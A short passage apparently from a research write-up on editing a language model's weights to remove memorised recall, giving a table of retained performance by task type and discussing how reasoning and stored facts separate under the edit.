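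| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Reasoning and recall evidently depend on partly different directions in the weights, but the separation is incomplete. The edited model sometimes reasoned through a word problem exactly as before but got the sum wrong, adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Common facts survived the edit much better than rare ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% from its original level, while accuracy on countries' largest cities changed little. A popular human answer might therefore be among the last things the edit removes.

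The edit could still be useful when the observations are in the prompt. It should weaken the assertions stored in the weights but leave the model able to read the clerk's report, so $\beta_o$ should rise relative to $\beta_s$. If the observations were also in the training text, the edit would probably damage the model's memory of both, especially the clerk's figures, because they are rare. A model that could no longer recall those figures would look as if it had never weighed them.
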